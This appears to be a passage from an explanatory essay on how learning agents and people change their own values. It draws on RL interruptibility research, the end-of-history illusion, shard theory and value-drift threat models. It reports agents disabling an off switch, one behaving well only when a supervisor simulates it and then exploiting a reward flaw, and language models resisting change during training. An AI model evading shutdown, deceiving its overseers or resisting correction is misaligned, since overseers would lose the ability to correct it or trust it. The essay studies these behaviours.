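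Sarsa's foresight is limited, however. It learns to avoid the flask only after getting drunk many times, so it can't learn in this way to avoid a change that happens only once. It also counts only the reward lost to drunkenness within an episode, and the whisky wears off before the next one. If each drink also slightly strengthened the agent's preference for whisky in every later episode, neither rule would count that against drinking.

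### Interruptions and the off switch

Ignoring one's own future errors can also be useful. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing for that trip. This lowers the average reward for going out to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns taught it to neglect carrying boxes in, which was the more important job.

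Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than as part of its environment. They prove that Q-learning then learns the policy that would be best without interruptions, provided that it still tries every action often enough. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes the goal as an agent that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Sarsa does not reach this goal, because it learns the value of its interrupted behaviour. A small change fixes this: when a person interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

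The repaired Sarsa still learns on-policy, so the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning can't be the whole explanation. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested both versions of Sarsa and *evolution strategies*, a method that varies whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. In the second environment, a supervisor may halt the agent on its way to the goal unless it first takes a detour to press a button that disables the off switch.

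| Learner | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Sarsa, using the action its policy chose | Yes | No |
| Sarsa, using the action that happened | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes |

Every learner that handled the whisky sensibly also disabled its off switch. The behaviour depends on whether the learner's estimates are based on the actions its policy chooses or on the actions the agent will really take, which are its effective policy. A designer can get good behaviour in both environments, but the designer, not the learner, has to decide beforehand which kinds of interference the learner should treat as facts about the world.

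A learner that takes full account of interference may also learn to deceive. In another of Langlois and Everitt's environments, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept catching it. In all 100 runs, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably preferable here, even though it earns less reward, because it makes the flaw obvious.

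Language models do well at whisky and gold without any training on it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of the grid and a list of moves, but no description of the goal or the dangers. Average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, and the researchers put the maximum at roughly 45. These scores don't show that the models foresaw what whisky would do to them. A drink is worth 5 points, so a score above the stated maximum may mean that a model drank and still reached the gold.

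The off-switch environment gives another reason for caution. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a very good safety score there because it never tried to avoid interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. After the supervisor halted it, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

### How well people predict their own change

People know that they change, which gives them an advantage over Q-learning, but they seem to underestimate how much. One form of this is *projection bias*, the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Economists often model it as a weighted average:

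predicted liking = (1 − α) × true future liking + α × present liking

When α is 0, the forecast is accurate, and when α is 1, the person expects no change. Suppose that instant alerts are worth 8 out of 10 to the woman with the phone while her father is in hospital, and will be worth 2 once he is home. If α is 0.5, she predicts that they will be worth 5 once he is home, and she may sign a year's contract that she regrets in a month.

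*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) suggests that people make a similar mistake about their personalities and values. Quoidbach and his colleagues surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them through a French television programme's website. Following them all for ten years was impractical, so the researchers compared people of different ages. For example, a 30-year-old might predict their personality at 40, and a 40-year-old might recall theirs at 30. If both were accurate, and the two generations changed alike, the predicted and remembered changes should be about the same size.

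In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire to describe themselves now, and then again to describe themselves either as they had been ten years earlier or as they expected to be ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The gap was modest, roughly 0.3 standard deviations judging by the published coefficient. A study of 2,717 people found the same for values such as security and success, and one of 7,130 people found it for preferences, including favourite food and best friend. In both, the gap narrowed with age but did not disappear. In the last study, of 170 people, participants offered more money to see their current favourite band in ten years' time than others offered to see a band now that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

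Jarrett (2013), in *The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories rather than on data about actual change. The gap would appear even if every forecast were right, as long as people exaggerated how different they used to be. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this to some extent. They compared their results with those of 3,808 American adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The measure is a correlation between the two sets of answers, so a higher number means less change:

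| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Actual tests ten years apart | 0.52 |
| Present self and remembered self | 0.51 |
| Present self and predicted self | 0.65 |

The memories match the measured change almost exactly, but this may not mean that the forecasts were wrong. The two groups took different tests in different countries, and two tests taken ten years apart also differ by chance. Someone who takes a test twice in a week won't give identical answers, whereas someone describing two selves in one sitting can copy most answers from one to the other. If the American test correlated 0.8 with itself after a week, the true stability over ten years would be about 0.52 / 0.8 = 0.65. That is what people predicted, so the error would lie in their memories instead. The 0.8 is an assumption, but it isn't unusual for a questionnaire.

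The study of preferences avoids most of the trouble with memory, because people rarely forget who their best friend was. It has a different problem, which the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out and the journalist Berreby reported. Suppose each of five preferences has a 30% chance of changing in ten years. The best guess for each is that it will stay the same, so a sensible person predicts no changes. On average, though, 1.5 of the five will change, and the chance that at least one does is 83%. Ten years later people will report more changes than anyone predicted, even though nobody made a mistake in predicting.

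Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person in the past ten years and how much they would change in the next ten. The gap appeared again, which partly answers Ellenberg, although this question again relies on memory. Other psychologists suspect that people are just reluctant to predict what they can't know. But the psychologist Leaf Van Boven, quoted by SciTechDaily, says that people don't hold the same belief about others, whose futures are surely no easier to predict.

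The illusion is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. Even an accurate forecast of how much a person will change would be of limited use for preventing the change, because the person would also need to know which experiences would cause it.

### Avoiding the rewards that change one's values

In 2022 Turner used shard theory to argue that an agent can protect its values if it understands how rewards reshape them. Such an agent can predict the rewards a situation will bring, consider what they would strengthen, and avoid the situation if it wouldn't want the result.

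Turner's main example is Alice, an atheist whose boyfriend, Rick, is religious. She has come to care about making Rick happy and about his opinion of her. Converting would help with both, but her other values would reject a plan to change her beliefs for a boyfriend's sake. In Turner's account, the plan therefore occurs to her in a form that hides its aim. She thinks that going to church with Rick would be respectful and might be interesting, and that she can always leave if she notices that it is persuading her. She goes and is rewarded for it. After enough Sundays she values church itself, and eventually she converts.

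One reader objected that all of Alice's values draw on the same knowledge, so if she can foresee the conversion when planning to please Rick, she should also foresee it when planning to protect her atheism. Turner answered that some planning may be unconscious and hidden from part of the mind, but was unsure how this would work. The example makes sense without a hidden plan. Alice may judge each Sunday on its own merits and find it pleasant and harmless, without accounting for her conversion, much as Q-learning ignores drunkenness when it estimates the value of an action.

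Avoidance would require Alice to turn down some pleasant Sundays with Rick. Turner also considered how an agent might accept a reward without being changed by it in the usual way. A reward strengthens whatever thoughts are active when it arrives, so someone whose captors stimulate their brain's reward centres could in principle imagine saving a puppy and become kinder instead of addicted. Turner doubted that people could fool their own brains this well. Another researcher added that the trick would work only for rare and predictable rewards, because an agent that used it all day would lose touch with reality.

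Turner himself uses a milder version. When a friend praises his writing, he turns his attention from the praise to the careful thinking that earned it, hoping to strengthen that thinking. He called this a hunch, and it seems untested.

Some language models have deliberately resisted change by adjusting their behaviour during training to keep their existing dispositions.

### When knowledge outweighs the reward

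Alice might not need to be so careful. Peli Grietzer, who has also written about shard theory, pointed out that one reward usually changes a person only slightly, but one experience can teach them a lot about what an act does. Grietzer imagines a man who cares about mathematics and studies it every evening. Someone gives him ketamine, and he takes it before sitting down to work. He enjoys it, which strengthens his tendency to take it again, but he also finds that he can't do any mathematics.

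Suppose he was at first equally likely to take the drug before work or not, a logit of 0. The pleasure adds 0.3, which alone would raise the chance of a second time from 50% to 57%. But he now knows that ketamine ruins his studies, so his love of mathematics subtracts 3. The logit becomes −2.7, which means that trying the drug has lowered his chance of taking it again to 6%, even though he enjoyed it.

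Grietzer suggested testing this by training an agent to jump high for rewards, then introducing potions that weaken its jumping but multiply its rewards enough to increase the total. An agent that cares about jumping should try a potion and then avoid them, while one that follows its total reward should keep drinking. Grietzer made the first prediction only tentatively, and whether it holds may depend on how fast the agent learns what potions do compared with how fast the rewards add up.

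The protection is also weaker than it looks. If the man takes ketamine on nine more evenings, perhaps because friends keep offering it, the rewards will cancel out what he learned. A drug with larger rewards, such as cocaine, may do this much sooner. Most importantly, he was lucky that the harm was obvious on the first evening. Alice's first visit to church does not make her religious, so she learns nothing from it that she would object to as an atheist. Grietzer's argument works best when an act's bad effects show at once, and worst when the agent would object only to the slow change in its values.

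### When the changed values do the judging

Alice has promised to leave if she notices that church is persuading her. But she has to keep that promise a few months later, when she likes the congregation and no longer finds the sermons silly. She may then think she is just keeping an open mind, even though she would once have called it persuasion.

Whether her resolution works depends on what she compares herself with. Suppose her sympathy for the religion rises by 3 points a month on a scale of 100, and she has resolved to leave after a rise of more than 5. If she compares herself each month with the month before, she will never leave, and her sympathy will have risen 36 points in a year. If she compares herself with a note she wrote before her first visit, she will leave in the second month. The note works because churchgoing can't alter it, although by then she may not care what she wrote.

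*Value drift threat models* describes the same difficulty for a very capable AI system that builds its own successors. Each successor might understand "caring about humans" a little differently, while traits such as making tools and seeking power persist because they stay useful. The system might notice the change and stop it. It might instead decide that the change was correct moral reasoning, or notice the change and be unable to stop it, like a heroin addict trying to quit. These cases are hypothetical and untested, but any learner would find it hard to rule out that it had wrongly approved a change, because mistaken moral reasoning can feel the same as good moral reasoning.

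### When a change is an improvement

Alice's conversion might be a mistake or the best thing that ever happened to her, and understanding how reward works isn't enough to determine which. People use at least three standards to judge such changes.

The simplest standard is whether the earlier self would approve. It rules out Alice's conversion and allows the pianist to practise scales to play better. It protects people from manipulation, and Turner's advice relies on it. But it protects bad values just as well as good ones. A man who grew up believing that slavery was just would probably have disapproved of the person he became after changing his mind. Earlier selves can also lack the experience to judge, as people often do before they have children.

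Approval by the later self avoids that problem, because the later self has lived with both sets of values. But this test is far too easy to pass. Turner mentions the old example of a pill that makes people enjoy killing, and someone who had taken it might feel only gratitude. The later self will always approve of a thorough enough change in values, so its approval is weak evidence that the change was good. Its disapproval is much stronger evidence that the change was bad. If even the addict who has a new craving disapproves of it, there is good reason to think the change was bad.

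A third standard counts a change as an improvement if it came about through reasons or evidence. Alice's conversion would meet this standard if arguments for God's existence had convinced her, but not if she had converted because Rick smiled at her every Sunday. One way to tell is to ask whether she would have become a Buddhist if Rick had been one.

This standard seems to rule out everything people learn from reward, but *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that rewards are a kind of evidence. On this view, the brain estimates how valuable things are, and a pleasant taste is evidence of value, not value itself, just as light on the retina is evidence of distance. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, and a person who knows its source can discount it. Reasoning can also correct the estimate, as when someone reads that a doughnut has 600 calories and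 wants it less.

If de Font-Reaulx is right, learning from reward can be a rational way to change, as long as the rewards reliably indicate what matters. He acknowledges that the learner won't arrive at the right values if the rewards are systematically misleading. If healthy eating is what matters but the learner is rewarded for sweetness, more experience just makes the learner surer of the wrong foods. Similarly, Rick's smiles are poor evidence that God exists, though they may be good evidence that churchgoing pleases Rick.

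The deeper objection is that a learner has to judge reasons with the dispositions that learning has changed. Alice had respectable reasons for going to church from the start. But by the time she weighs the arguments for God's existence, months of pleasant Sundays may have made weak arguments look strong to her. She could sincerely report that reason had convinced her, though a friend who knew her history might doubt it.

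The third standard still seems the best, because it allows for moral progress without making the pill acceptable. It works better if the earlier self chooses how to judge the change but not the verdict. For example, before her first visit, Alice could write down what would count as a good argument for God's existence, and later ask someone who has never met Rick whether she has heard one.
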